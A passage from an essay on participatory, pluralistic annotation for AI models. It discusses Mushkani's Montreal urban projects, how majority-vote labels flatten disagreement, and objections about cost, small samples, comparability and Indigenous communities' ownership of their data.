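The majority rule is a more likely case of flattening than the reduction from 634 concepts to six criteria, because participants helped to choose the criteria. The rule was adopted to meet the needs of the training method, and it removed conflicts between criteria that the annotators had recorded. Mushkani suggests training the model on each criterion separately and having it learn neutral answers too.

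In the second project, 12 people rated 60 locations on 20 streets for inclusivity, and the researchers applied a model trained on these ratings to around 45,000 street images, or about 750 for each rated location. Participants associated inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, which a camera can't record, so the model may have learned to favour streets that look pleasant. Maps of its scores could stigmatise a neighbourhood, and Mushkani wants community partners to have authority over publishing them.

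The third project compared seven models with 12 people who had described 100 urban scenes along 30 dimensions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. On some dimensions, though, the people disagreed with one another more than they would have by chance. A low score on those dimensions is weak evidence that a model performed badly, because there was no agreed answer for it to match.

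Mushkani worked on all three projects and selected them for their relevance, so they show how flattening can happen but not how common it is. The paper proposes a checklist for auditing who can contest a system's categories, but nobody has shown that using it improves anything. The argument probably applies to Indigenous knowledge, because annotators working with it face the same fixed labels and majority rules. But the urban cases don't test the hardest part of the problem, which is knowledge that outsiders should not have.

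### Practical objections

Involving people in this way takes a lot of time and money. The Montreal project held six workshops to collect concepts, then another workshop and 34 interviews to reduce them to six criteria, all for one subject in one city. Nobody could repeat that for every people and every subject a chatbot covers, and the requests would exhaust a small community long before they strained a large company's budget. Mushkani proposes paying participants, providing translation and limiting the work each project requires of them. Developers could also concentrate on categories that affect important decisions, such as those in software that assesses land claims. For other categories, they could rely on retrieval from existing archives, where the communities agree.

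Another objection is that datasets this small prove nothing. If four out of four annotators choose "medicine", the true share of the community who would do so could plausibly be as low as 40 per cent. This is a good objection when the question is what members of a community think, but a poor one when the question is what the community's rules are. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph is restricted needs an answer from whoever has the authority to give it, and asking more people would not make that answer more valid. The difficulty is establishing who has that authority, which statistics can't settle.

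If every people used its own categories, researchers would also find it harder to pool data or compare models. Parallel schemes solve much of this problem, because an item can keep a standard label for comparison and a local one for use. Some comparisons need no shared categories; *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), for example, compares models' open-ended writing with individual people's responses. Wu and Bodhwani also ask researchers to state which kind of pluralism they are testing, whose judgements they used and how many people were in each group. Reporting these details would at least prevent misleading comparisons.

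The objection about ownership is harder to answer. A company that kept every annotator's label, linked several category schemes and offered a perspective for each people would still own the model, set its price and decide when to withdraw it. It would also have collected more data from Indigenous people than before. Craig's complaint that companies will sell answers to Māori people about their own ancestry applies even if the answers are excellent.

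Procedural pluralism helps communities if it gives them the power to stop a release, but it doesn't give them a share of the revenue. Communities have more bargaining power when they host an archive themselves and license access to it, as Te Hiku does with its language tools, because they can cut off a company that breaks the terms. This works only while the company needs access, and it may no longer need access once it has trained a model on a copy.
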